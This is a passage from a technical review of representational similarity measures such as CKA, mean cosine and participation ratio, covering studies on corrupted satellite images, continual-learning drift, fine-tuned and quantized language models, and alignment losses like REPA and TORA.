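Valence could also remain in the representation without being the first principal component. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, valence with variance 1.1 and another feature with variance 1.0, and the variances are swapped in the next layer. CKA between the layers is 0.995, and each emotion's vector has hardly moved. But the first principal component has switched from valence to the other feature, so its correlation with valence drops from 1 to 0. The cosine between the two layers' first components is also 0.

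A similar effect may explain the low cosines between valence directions. With Apertus's own stories, no cosine exceeded 0.49 in absolute value, even between adjacent layers. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered directions may be noise. A real direction is unlikely to turn sharply at every layer, because residual connections carry most of the stream from one layer to the next.

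One could test whether valence is still decodable in Gemma after layer 18 by training a probe to predict the human ratings from the whole vector and evaluating it on emotions left out of training. Applying that probe to neighbouring layers without retraining would show whether valence keeps the same direction.

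## Comparing the same layer after further training or on corrupted inputs

A low cosine between two layers of a network is hard to interpret because the layers may use different coordinates. Much of this difficulty disappears when a layer is compared with itself before further training or on uncorrupted inputs. If only the inputs change, the weights are identical and so are the coordinates. If the network has trained further, both versions started from the same coordinates, and training caused any rotation since then. In either case, a low cosine means that the vectors themselves changed direction.

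A change in a layer's representations affects predictions differently in the two settings. When inputs are corrupted, the later layers stay fixed, so they receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. During further training, the later layers can adapt to the change.

Both versions of the model must process the same inputs. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) compares checkpoints of models that control robots. Each checkpoint acts differently, so the two robots would see different scenes within a few frames. To avoid this, the paper runs both checkpoints on the same recorded frames.

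### Three measurements on corrupted satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues kept their image encoders frozen and corrupted the images from four classification datasets with simulated clouds, motion blur and sensor noise, each at five severities. They compared the representations of clean and corrupted images at four depths in 15 of their 16 encoders, leaving out a baseline with random filters. They recorded CKA, the mean cosine and the *participation ratio*, which is the effective number of dimensions $p$ in the earlier bound on linear maps.

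The participation ratio $p$ is 100 if 100 components have equal variance, and 1 if one component has all the variance. Unlike the other two measures, it describes one space at a time, so two unrelated spaces can have the same value.

The researchers wanted the cosine because it can fall when every image has moved but CKA is still high. They added the participation ratio to catch a collapse onto fewer dimensions, which CKA can miss if the lost directions had little variance. Three constructed changes show how the measures complement one another:

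| Change | Mean cosine | CKA | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn every vector by 60 degrees | 0.50 | 1.00 | no change |
| Keep the 23 largest of 768 components, with variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | about 0.72 | 0.99 | 32 to 9 |
| Multiply one of 100 equal features by 10 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 100 to 4 |

The last row shows that the participation ratio can fall without any loss of information. All 100 features are still there, but one now has most of the variance.

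### High CKA with overconfident errors

Eight of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs. The two groups were about equally accurate on clean images, but their final-layer representations responded differently to corruption:

| | Satellite or aerial | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between clean and corrupted images | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| CKA from mildest to most severe corruption | 0.93 to 0.71 | 0.83 to 0.40 |
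| Participation ratio on clean images | 13 | 31 |
| Images with above-median movement and a wrong prediction made with over 90% confidence | 14% | 6% |

Encoders with higher CKA also tended to become more overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by CKA and by the increase in calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The rank correlation was positive in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, with a median of 0.39, and was statistically significant in six. These 15 results are not independent, because every combination uses the same encoders.

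Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders are "rigid". If corruption barely moves the representation, the probe's confidence should barely fall. But CKA alone cannot show that the vectors barely moved, and accuracy dropped sharply under the same corruptions. With medium-severity clouds, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%. Because the probe was fixed, the vectors must have moved far enough to change many of its predictions.

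If clouds shifted every image's representation by the same amount, that would explain the high CKA, low accuracy and high confidence. Suppose that images of two equally common classes lie at +1 and −1, and a probe multiplies this coordinate by 4 to get the logit for the first class. On clean images, the probe is always right, with 98% confidence. If clouds add 3 to every coordinate, the classes lie at 4 and 2, and the probe assigns every image to the first class with more than 99.9% confidence. Accuracy falls to 50% and the mean cosine between clean and cloudy representations falls from 1 to 0, but CKA is still 1.

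The difference in participation ratio could also account for part of the CKA gap. Suppose that a representation spreads its variance evenly over $p$ of its $D$ dimensions, and corruption adds unrelated noise in all $D$. If the noise is $r$ times as long as the original vectors, then with plenty of samples

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + p\,(2r^2+r^4)/D}}$$

With 768 dimensions and noise twice as long as the vectors, CKA is 0.84 for $p=13$ and 0.71 for $p=31$, while the mean cosine is about 0.45 in both cases. An encoder that uses fewer dimensions can therefore have a higher CKA even if its vectors move just as far.

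The mean cosine would help test both explanations, but the paper reports no cosine values. Another test would be to subtract the average shift from the corrupted representations and reapply the old probe. If accuracy recovered, that would show that the shift had caused the drop.

The measure of overconfident errors counts an image as having moved a lot if its movement is above the median, so half of the images qualify for every encoder, however little they moved. The 14% and 6% therefore reflect confident mistakes more than large movements.

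One encoder, Panopticon, does not fit the pattern, with a CKA of 0.79 but the fewest overconfident errors of this kind. Its training prepared it for images from any sensor, which may explain the exception, but the researchers did not test this. They describe the whole analysis as correlational, and they used a single random seed. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training method, so the results cannot isolate the effect of satellite imagery.

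### A noise floor for paired measurements

Lehmann and colleagues computed CKA and cosine on a random split-half of the clean test activations to establish a "noise floor". This choice is doubtful because both measures need the same image in row $i$ of both matrices, and a random split normally puts different images in each half.

With the study's small-sample correction, CKA between the halves would be close to 0 for any encoder. The mean cosine would reflect anisotropy. These scores are useful null baselines, but they do not show how much CKA and the mean cosine vary when nothing important has changed.

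A frozen encoder gives the same vector each time it processes the same image, so a properly paired comparison of clean images with themselves scores exactly 1. The researcher can still measure sampling error by splitting the data in half, keeping each clean image with its corrupted version, and comparing the clean-to-corrupted scores from the two halves. To find out how much movement is harmless, the researcher could shift each clean image by a pixel and compare the representations before and after.

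### Replay lets vectors drift while the classes stay apart

A network's representations may change during further training even while it keeps its old abilities. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Yikai Si and Shanshan Qin trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five ImageNet classes. After every task, they ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network. They trained ten networks for each learning method.

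With *experience replay*, the network trains on stored images from earlier tasks while it learns a new one. This method gave the best overall retention, but the representations of the first task's images kept drifting. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between adjacent checkpoints and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. The correlation between each image's old and new vectors fell substantially over the same intervals. Si and Qin plot these correlations but do not give their values.

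They do give figures for a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, trained with replay on 18 simple cognitive tasks. Accuracy was at least 95% for almost every task at every checkpoint. For checkpoints 17 tasks apart, the average correlations were:

| What the vectors contain | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each unit's average activity over a trial | 0.63 |
| All units' activity throughout a trial | 0.59 |
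| One unit's activity over the course of a trial | 0.43 |

These are Pearson correlations, which subtract the mean of each vector's own entries, not each unit's mean across the dataset. If some units are always more active than others, even unrelated trials will correlate. A baseline from shuffled trials would show how much of the 0.59 is specific to the trial.

Si and Qin conclude that much of the drift in the image network is consistent with changes that roughly preserve the arrangement of the images. The CKA values support this for the broad arrangement, but the probe images come from only five classes. Suppose a quarter of the variance separates the classes and the rest is spread evenly over 100 dimensions within them. If the arrangement within every class were completely lost, CKA would still be

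$$\frac{0.25^2/4}{0.25^2/4 + 0.75^2/100} = 0.74$$

This is within the range reported after 19 further tasks. Computing CKA within each class would show whether the arrangement of samples within classes also survived, and fitting a rotation would show how much of the drift that rotation explains.

The number of images also affects CKA scores. Si and Qin flatten each stage's output into a vector of between about 25,000 and 200,000 numbers, and their formula for CKA does not correct for small samples. Chance could therefore raise the scores, although uneven variance across dimensions would limit the effect. For unrelated Gaussian data, the expected score is about $p/(p+n)$, where $n$ is the number of images and $p$ is the participation ratio, used in place of the number of neurons. Shuffling the images in one of the two sets of activations and recomputing CKA would measure the effect directly.

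In stage 1, by contrast, CKA was only about 0.64 even between adjacent checkpoints, and it varied widely between networks. Yet the per-image correlations fell more slowly in early stages than in later ones. A large component shared by all the images could produce this combination, because it keeps the correlations high but is removed when CKA centres the data. Changes in vector length alone don't explain it, because Si and Qin's version of CKA also scales every vector to length 1 first.

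In Si and Qin's replay results, vectors drifted a long way while accuracy on the old task stayed high, so drift does not by itself show forgetting. *Stable-Drift* (2025) averages the cosine distance between an image's old and new vectors over several layers, and treats a high value as a sign that the model has forgotten the image. Unlike ordinary CKA, this gives a score for each sample, so it can help to select samples for rehearsal. A drop in accuracy on those samples would be better evidence of forgetting.

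### Holding the old representation in place

Si and Qin compared replay with *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. With the strong penalty they used, the representations barely drifted, but the network learned later tasks poorly. A third method, which trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, allowed an intermediate amount of drift. The methods also differed in how well the network retained old tasks and how far its weights moved, so this comparison cannot show that drift itself helps learning.

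In a further experiment that also used replay, Si and Qin saved the stage 3 and stage 4 vectors of the probe images after the first task. During later tasks, they penalised the squared distance between the new vectors and the saved ones. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but it lowered accuracy on the new tasks.

This is better evidence of a trade-off because the learning method stays the same, but it does not establish that drift is necessary. The penalty adds another objective to training, and Si and Qin acknowledge that a different way of limiting drift might impair new learning less. Squared distance also penalizes a harmless rotation as much as a change in the arrangement of the images. The experiment therefore does not show whether new learning suffered because the penalty fixed the old coordinates or because it preserved the old arrangement.

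### Fine-tuned language models change most near the output

In fine-tuned language models, the largest changes often occur in the last layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using CKA, the mean cosine and the distance between the two versions' average vectors.

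In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The distance between the averages was below 1 in most layers but rose steeply over the last five, peaking above 12. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine followed the same pattern, but they give no values in the text.

Centring removes the shift in the average, so that shift cannot have caused the fall in CKA. It may have caused much of the fall in the cosine, which was computed on uncentred vectors. The distance of 12 is hard to judge by itself because the representations become much larger near the output. Dividing it by the typical vector length would show how large the shift is relative to the representations.

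*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found the largest changes in later layers, using CKA on four models. This does not show that those layers cause the new behaviour. The paper takes a CKA of 1 to mean that fine-tuning left a layer's representation unchanged, but a rotation or a shared shift would also give 1. A per-sample cosine of 1 would rule out both.

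Both studies compare the start of training with the end. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) instead computes the cosine with the base model after every 400 training samples, for 100 held-out examples per task at three layers. These repeated measurements can distinguish an early jump from gradual drift, even if both end at the same cosine.

### Large gains in ability with almost no change in CKA

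Training can change a model's behaviour considerably even when CKA is very high. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) followed language models through two stages of training. The first was *mid-training* on about 27 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code and science. The second was reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The study computed CKA at every layer on 200 prompts and measured how often each model solved mathematics problems from MATH500.

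| Model | Stage | Lowest CKA on mathematics prompts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | Mid-training | 0.63 | 16.9% to 75.5% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.9997 | 75.5% to 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Mid-training | 0.78 | 2.6% to 43.1% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.9996 | 43.1% to 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Mid-training | 0.41 | 66.6% to 61.6% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.9993 | 61.6% to 83.0% |

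In the most striking case, Nemotron-H's performance declined slightly during mid-training, when its CKA fell furthest, and improved by 21 points during reinforcement learning, even though its CKA stayed above 0.999.

Where the change occurred also depended on the model and the text. Granite changed most at its final layer, where CKA was 0.63 on mathematics prompts but about 0.89 on general text. Nemotron-H had its lowest CKA at layer 48, and CKA rose to about 0.75 by the final layer. LLaMA changed most on web text, where its lowest CKA was about 0.71, at layer 29. Averaging CKA over layers or types of text would hide these differences.

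Runwal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the arrangement that mid-training created. The weights changed hundreds of times less during reinforcement learning than during mid-training, which supports this conclusion. The study did not compute a per-sample cosine between activations, but a large rotation seems unlikely with such small weight changes.

The setup may also make the two versions look more alike than they are in use. Both process identical prompts, and changes at a few tokens have little effect because the vectors are averaged over all tokens. When the models write their own solutions, small differences can accumulate. If two models would choose a different token at 1% of positions, almost no pair of 1,000-token answers would be identical.

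The researchers repeatedly drew 100 of the 200 prompts and found that CKA varied by at most 0.0001. The scores are therefore stable, but this check doesn't test for small-sample bias, which would raise the score in every draw. That bias is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two training stages, because both comparisons use the same number of prompts.

### Small differences between fine-tuned models

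When all the scores are close to 1, their ranking can be misleading. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same updates to cancer guidelines in four question formats, then compared each version with the base model on 1,992 cancer cases. Movement in the table is the distance each vector moved divided by its original length, averaged over cases and layers. Accuracy is from a separate test of cancer staging, where the base model scored 57.6%.

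| Question format | Movement | Mean CKA | Staging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching several cases to shared answers | 0.039 | 0.9943 | 64.8% |
| Fill in the blank | 0.047 | 0.9932 | 61.5% |
| Multiple selection | 0.049 | 0.9914 | 61.7% |
| Short answer | 0.055 | 0.9902 | 62.7% |

Huang and colleagues point out that the matching format gave the best accuracy with the least movement. Among the other three formats, however, accuracy rose slightly with movement. Four models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, and the researchers call the analysis diagnostic, not causal.

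They plot the cosine distance at the final layer without giving values, but we can bound it from how far the vectors moved. Average movement at that layer ranged from 0.097 to 0.127 of a vector's length, and a vector that moves by 0.127 of its length has a cosine of at least about 0.992 with its old position. Both kinds of similarity were therefore very high for all four formats.

Linear probes for cancer type also had similar accuracy across formats, ranging from 97.8% to 98.5% on a test set of about 400 cases, a difference of roughly three cases.

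Differences this small need a baseline from repeated training, and so does the comparison in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* between a model fine-tuned on clean data and one fine-tuned on noisy data. Because the paper uses centred cosine, a shift shared by all samples cannot explain a disagreement with CKA. But two models trained on the same clean data would also differ somewhat if they saw the examples in a different order. Training a second clean model and comparing it with the first would show how much of the measured change comes from the noise.

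## Training experiments that align samples one by one or match their pairwise similarities

Researchers usually compute similarity scores on networks that are already trained. Adding a score to the training objective instead lets them raise one kind of agreement deliberately and see what else improves. These experiments use a frozen *teacher* network, which supplies the reference space, and a *student* network, which trains on its normal task with an extra penalty for low agreement with the teacher.

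### REPA: cosine through a trained projector

Most of this work builds on REPA, a method that Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) introduced for image generation in *Representation Alignment for Generation*. The student is a diffusion transformer, which learns to create images by removing noise. The teacher is usually the image encoder DINOv2. Both networks divide an image into patches and produce one vector per patch. The student receives a noisy image and the teacher receives the clean version, so the student has to infer what the clean image contains.

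Let $h_i$ be the student's vector for patch $i$ at a chosen layer and $y_i$ the teacher's vector for the same patch. The alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\phi(h_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a projector, a small network that trains alongside the student and has no role after training.

This loss resembles the mean cosine, but the projector makes it depend much less on the choice of coordinates. Like any fitted linear map, the projector's first layer can undo a rotation, an offset or an uneven stretch of the student's vectors, so these don't affect the lowest loss the projector can reach.

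REPA therefore favours a student layer from which a small network can predict the direction of each teacher vector. A layer could allow perfect prediction and still have a raw cosine of 0 and a low CKA with the teacher. REPA also doesn't require the student's vectors to be predictable from the teacher's, so the student can keep information that the teacher discards, such as exact colours.

Yu and colleagues report that alignment let the student match an unaligned model with more than 17.5 times less training. After 400,000 steps, the student reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 7.9. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

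### Global information or spatial structure

Yu and colleagues found that teachers whose features supported more accurate linear probes led to better images. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Matters for Representation Alignment* with 27 image encoders as teachers. Across these encoders, the absolute correlation between ImageNet probe accuracy and FID was only 0.26.

A measure of spatial structure did much better, with a correlation of 0.85. It is the average cosine between nearby patches of an image minus the average cosine between distant ones. Three other measures of spatial structure had correlations between 0.85 and 0.89. All four are relational, since they use only the similarities between patches within the teacher's space.

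Aligning to PE-Core-G, a large encoder with a probe accuracy of 82.8%, gave an FID of 32.3. Aligning to a much smaller encoder derived from it and tuned for spatial tasks gave a better FID of about 21, although that encoder's probe accuracy was only 53.1%. Even aligning to SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptors of local edges and gradients, improved on training without alignment.

The 27 encoders differ in many ways, so the correlations alone can't show what causes the gain. Singh and colleagues therefore altered one teacher, DINOv2, by adding a multiple of its class token, a vector that summarises the whole image, to every patch vector. As the multiple rose from 0 to 0.5, probe accuracy improved from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4.

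Adding the same vector to every patch in an image introduces a shared offset, which distorts an uncentred cosine but would not change CKA computed over the patches of that image. Worse generation after adding such a vector therefore does not necessarily mean that global information is harmful.

Suppose every patch vector in an image is the sum of a shared component of length 3 and its own component of length 1, at right angles to each other. A projector that outputs only the shared component scores a cosine of 0.95 on every patch without distinguishing between them. The shared component also shrinks the spatial measure. If the patches' own components have a cosine of 0.5 for nearby patches and 0 for distant ones, adding the shared component reduces the measure from 0.5 to 0.05. The harm may therefore come from how the cosine loss weights information, even if the global information is useful.

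### What iREPA changes

Singh and colleagues made two changes to REPA and called the result iREPA. The first, *spatial normalisation* of the teacher, subtracts some or all of each image's average patch vector, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over that image's patches. This resembles the centring and standardising used to detect a misleading cosine, but the average comes from one image instead of the whole dataset, so it removes content specific to that image as well as any direction common to all images.

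The second change replaces the projector, a three-layer network that processes each patch separately, with a single convolution that combines each patch with its immediate neighbours. Singh and colleagues had found that the original projector blurred the differences between patches.

The table shows FID after 100,000 training steps with four teachers:

| Teacher | REPA | Convolution only | Normalisation only | Both (iREPA) |
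|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 19.1 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| DINOv3-B | 21.5 | 17.8 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| WebSSL-1B | 26.1 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| PE-Core-G | 32.4 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 18.2 |

With REPA, the best and worst teachers are 13 points apart. Normalisation alone reduces the gap to 4 points, and both changes together reduce it to 2. Much of the apparent difference in teacher quality therefore came from the way REPA compared the vectors. PE-Core-G had useful spatial structure, but the plain cosine loss transferred it poorly.

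iREPA improved results at this stage with all 27 encoders, but its advantage shrank with further training. After 400,000 steps, it lowered FID from 10.4 to 7.8 with PE-Core-G and only from 7.8 to 7.5 with DINOv2. For a good teacher, the benefit is mostly faster training.

Enforcing alignment can also suppress information that the student needs for reconstruction, as *RouteREPA* (2026) finds in transformers that generate pixels directly instead of working in a compressed space. RouteREPA adds small trained components that decide how much of each intermediate representation to use for alignment and how much for generation. Agreement with a classifier-like teacher is thus a poor goal in itself if the task depends on details that the teacher ignores.

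### TORA: three losses with the same student and teacher

The image experiments vary the teacher but always use a cosine loss. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, compared losses directly on 3D assembly, in which a model must move the separate parts of an object into place. The student is a transformer that starts from randomly placed points and learns how each one should move. The teacher is Uni3D-L, a frozen encoder that receives the clean points. A three-layer projector maps the student's vector for each point into the teacher's space, and one of three losses compares the results:

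- The cosine loss raises the cosine between each point's projected vector and its teacher vector.
- The contrastive loss also pushes the projected vector away from the teacher's vectors for all other points.
- The CKA loss is 1 minus the CKA between the two sets of vectors, computed on 1,024 randomly chosen points.

The main result is part accuracy, the percentage of parts that end up close enough to their correct positions:

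| Task | No alignment | Contrastive | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken objects, 2–20 parts | 93.2 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Broken objects, 21–33 parts | 62.1 | 62.6 | 72.4 | 71.7 |
| Furniture and other objects made of parts | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 69.1 |
| Two objects that fit together | 65.4 | 60.4 | 68.9 | 71.5 |

Lee and colleagues say that CKA consistently performs best, but cosine did slightly better on objects with 21 to 33 pieces. On the first three tasks, the cosine loss already gave most or all of the gain. CKA added most when two separate objects had to fit together, where it also reduced the average rotation error from 12.0 to 10.0 degrees.

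These differences are small but probably real. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. CKA's advantage in part accuracy was 1.4 points on furniture and 2.8 on paired objects, each about nine times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations across seeds. They report no repeated runs for the one task where cosine did better.

CKA also sped up training the most. On furniture, the student reached the unaligned model's best accuracy 3.3 times sooner with CKA, 2.2 times with cosine and 1.8 times with the contrastive loss. On broken objects, it did so 6.9 times sooner with CKA.

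Aligning later layers worked better than aligning early ones, and layer 5 gave the best accuracy. In a model trained without alignment, the later layers already separated the parts more clearly and were more sensitive to their positions. Alignment therefore helped most in the layers where the student was already forming the kind of structure the teacher could supply.

### Why the CKA loss did better

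With either loss, the student can use its own coordinates, because the projector's final linear layer can learn whatever rotation the cosine loss needs. That freedom is therefore unlikely to explain CKA's advantage. Unlike the cosine loss, CKA removes the shared offset, considers pairs of points together, and gives high-variance directions more weight. Testing a centred cosine loss, like the one that spatial normalisation produces in iREPA, would show how much of CKA's advantage comes from centring alone.

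Results with the contrastive loss suggest that relations between points matter. The loss reduced accuracy by 5 points on paired objects, the only one of the six test sets with two separate objects. Lee and colleagues point out that it pushes apart points on different objects, even when those points need to meet. On the other five test sets, the change in accuracy ranged from a drop of 1.3 points to a gain of 5.6.

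Combining the losses did not help. On paired objects, accuracy fell from 71.5% with CKA alone to 70.0% with cosine added, 68.5% with the contrastive loss added and 67.7% with all three. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to competing gradients. Extra losses can also increase the total weight on alignment at the expense of the main task, so a comparison that kept the total weight fixed would be clearer.

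They also tested whether CKA merely makes better use of a strong teacher. The table gives part accuracy on paired objects with the two best and two worst of the teachers they compared on this task:

| Loss | Uni3D-G | Uni3D-L | Find3D | PatchAlign3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 72.2 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 66.0 |
| CKA | 73.3 | 71.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Advantage of CKA | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

CKA was better with all four teachers, and its advantage did not depend on their strength. However, accuracy varied more with the choice of teacher (by up to 6.2 points with the cosine loss) than with the choice of loss (by at most 2.6 points).

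Two other teachers, Sonata and Concerto, were trained on whole scenes instead of single objects. With the same CKA loss on broken objects, aligning to Concerto improved only marginally on the unaligned model, and aligning to Sonata at best matched it. Matching a teacher's pairwise similarities helps only if those similarities suit the task.

As with images, classification accuracy did not reliably predict which teacher would help. Across six encoders, its correlation with part accuracy was −0.04. Performance on a probe that identified the surfaces where parts touch had a correlation of 0.94 with part accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.99).

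Both lines of work therefore favour relational information, but the relations are between patches of one image or points on one object. Most of the CKA scores in earlier sections are based on similarities between different inputs. Evidence that the arrangement of patches within an image helps generation does not show that the arrangement of images across a dataset would also help.

### How much depends on the projector

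Changing the projector can matter more than changing the loss, because the projector can absorb so much. In *ROCKET*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2026) aligned several layers of OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model, with layers of a vision model that reconstructs 3D geometry. They used a cosine loss throughout and measured success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

Without alignment, the robot succeeded 96.4% of the time. With a separate projector for each layer, overall success fell to 80.0%, and success on one group of tasks fell from 97.6% to 42.2%. With one projector shared by all layers, overall success rose to 98.2%. The loss rewarded the same kind of agreement in both aligned versions, so a bad result from one cosine loss is weak evidence against per-sample alignment in general.

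Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to conflicting gradients. With separate projectors, the alignment losses at different layers pushed the early layers in nearly unrelated directions. Sharing the projector made those directions more consistent. Their gradient comparison is valid because all the gradients are expressed in the same layer's coordinates.

A second piece of evidence is weaker. Sun and colleagues flattened each projector's weights into a single vector and found cosines near zero between projectors, which they interpret as a sign of different mappings. But two projectors that compute the same function can have nearly orthogonal weight vectors if their hidden neurons are in a different order. Comparing the projectors' outputs on the same inputs would avoid this problem.

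### A CKA loss for low-precision language models

A student that starts as a copy of the teacher needs no projector. *Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied language models compressed to NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. Rounding to this format lowers accuracy, and a standard remedy is to train the compressed model to match the original's output probabilities by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them.

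Tu and colleagues added a CKA loss between matching layers of the two models. At every training step, they rescaled it to the same size as the KL loss. The extra loss increased the time per step by 0.5% and peak memory by 7%. They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME25), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

| Model | Version | AIME25 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Mean CKA | Last-layer CKA |
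|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Original | 89.1 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Rounded only | 85.0 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| | KL loss | 87.9 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 0.958 | 0.740 |
| | KL and CKA losses | 88.3 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Original | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Rounded only | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| | KL loss | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
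| | KL and CKA losses | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Adding the CKA loss improved five of the six results and left the other unchanged. Some gains are tiny. AIME25 has 30 problems, and each model attempted each problem 16 times, so Nemotron's gain of 0.4 points is about two answers out of 480, and Qwen's gain of 3.8 points is about 18.

The same table shows that higher CKA does not always mean higher accuracy. Compared with rounding alone, training with the KL loss alone made both models less similar to the originals but generally more accurate. For Qwen, the rounded model had the highest CKA of the three compressed versions but the lowest accuracy on every test. Small rounding errors can make a long solution go wrong even when they barely change the dominant directions of the representations.

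Tu and colleagues describe the drop in last-layer CKA under the KL loss as hidden degradation, but some of the drop may be harmless. The output head normalises each token's final vector, so rescaling the vectors by different factors could lower CKA without affecting the predictions. Reporting the per-sample cosine as well would show whether this happened.

The experiment also does not show whether the loss has to be relational. Tu and colleagues argue that matching activations one by one would be brittle in a low-precision model, but they did not test a pointwise loss. The two models have equal widths and start with the same coordinates, so even a plain cosine loss would have been a fair comparison.

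### Nested embeddings

A CKA loss is especially convenient when the two spaces have different widths. In a *nested embedding*, the first 16 numbers of a vector must work as an embedding on their own, as must the first 32, the first 64 and so on. *MIPIC* (Phung, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained such embeddings for text, using a CKA loss at several layers to match each shortened set of token vectors to the full-width set. The loss covers only the most important tokens, from the top 20% for the shortest vectors to the top 70% for the longest shortened ones.

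CKA's emphasis on large components is useful in this training loss, though it makes CKA worse at detecting small amounts of missing information. A 16-number vector can't hold everything in a 768-number one, but it can reach a high CKA by keeping the 16 largest components, so the target is achievable. With the variances from the earlier deletion example, that CKA would be 0.98.

MIPIC also trains the short vectors to preserve which tokens matter most and links successive layers with a contrastive loss. The table compares it with the standard training method for nested embeddings, using BERT on a sentence-similarity test (STS12) and a tweet-classification test (TweetEval):

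| Test | Vector length | Standard method | MIPIC without CKA and token-importance matching | Full MIPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 16 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| | 32 | 59.8 | 62.4 | 64.9 |
| | 768 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| TweetEval | 16 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| | 32 | 60.5 | 59.3 | 62.3 |
| | 768 | 70.7 | 70.2 | 71.3 |

The gains over the standard method are largest for short vectors. On STS12, most of the improvement remains without the two matching losses, but on TweetEval most of it disappears. Phung and colleagues removed both losses together, so the contribution of CKA alone is unknown. The full method processes 62% fewer training examples per second than the standard method.

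### Why a useful loss can be a poor diagnostic

A similarity measure can be useful as a training loss without being a good diagnostic. A loss only has to push the network in a helpful direction, often in combination with other losses, while a diagnostic has to give different scores to networks that differ in the property of interest. In the compressed language models, adding a CKA loss improved accuracy, but the version of Qwen with the highest CKA was the least accurate.

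Optimising a similarity score also weakens it as evidence. A high CKA might suggest that two networks share useful structure, but after training on CKA, it shows that the optimiser succeeded, which it could have done in several ways. In an extreme case, Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce CKA maps chosen in advance, and large changes in the scores had little effect on accuracy. A student can also raise its raw cosine with the teacher by reproducing the teacher's average vector for every input.

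In the compressed Nemotron model, the rise in last-layer CKA from 0.740 to 0.985 confirms that the added loss worked as intended. The independent evidence of benefit is the model's accuracy on tasks that the loss did not include.

In REPA and TORA, training improves the agreement between the teacher and the projector's output, so a low final loss may partly reflect a better projector. To find out what changed in the student, researchers have to compare its own layer with the teacher, using new inputs and preferably a different measure. Yu and colleagues used CKNNA, which counts only neighbouring samples. CKNNA is not fully independent of the cosine loss, because a student that predicts the teacher's vectors well will often give samples the same neighbours as the teacher does.

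A stronger control would be to train a second student with the same loss and projector but pair each image with the teacher's vectors for a different image. If the second student improved as much as the first, the benefit would have come from the extra training signal and not from agreement about the content of each image.

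## Whether either score tracks decodable information and model behaviour

Readers often take a high similarity score to mean that two networks hold the same information, or that they solve a task in the same way. These are different claims and need different evidence:

- Two representations are *similar* if they score high on a measure such as CKA or cosine alignment.
- They hold the same *decodable* information if decoders of a chosen kind can recover the same things from both.
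- A network *uses* information if changing it in the representation changes what the network does.

In the earlier example, deleting one feature in 100 left CKA at 0.995, even though that feature held the only information that mattered. This is an extreme case, so it does not show how closely similarity scores, decodable information and model behaviour usually track one another.

### CKA as an average over decoding tasks

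*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* connects CKA to decoding in a few steps. Let $z$ be a list of target values, one for each of the $n$ inputs. A linear readout predicts them from the centred layer matrix $X$, with weights $w$ that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw - \frac{1}{2}w^\top w$$

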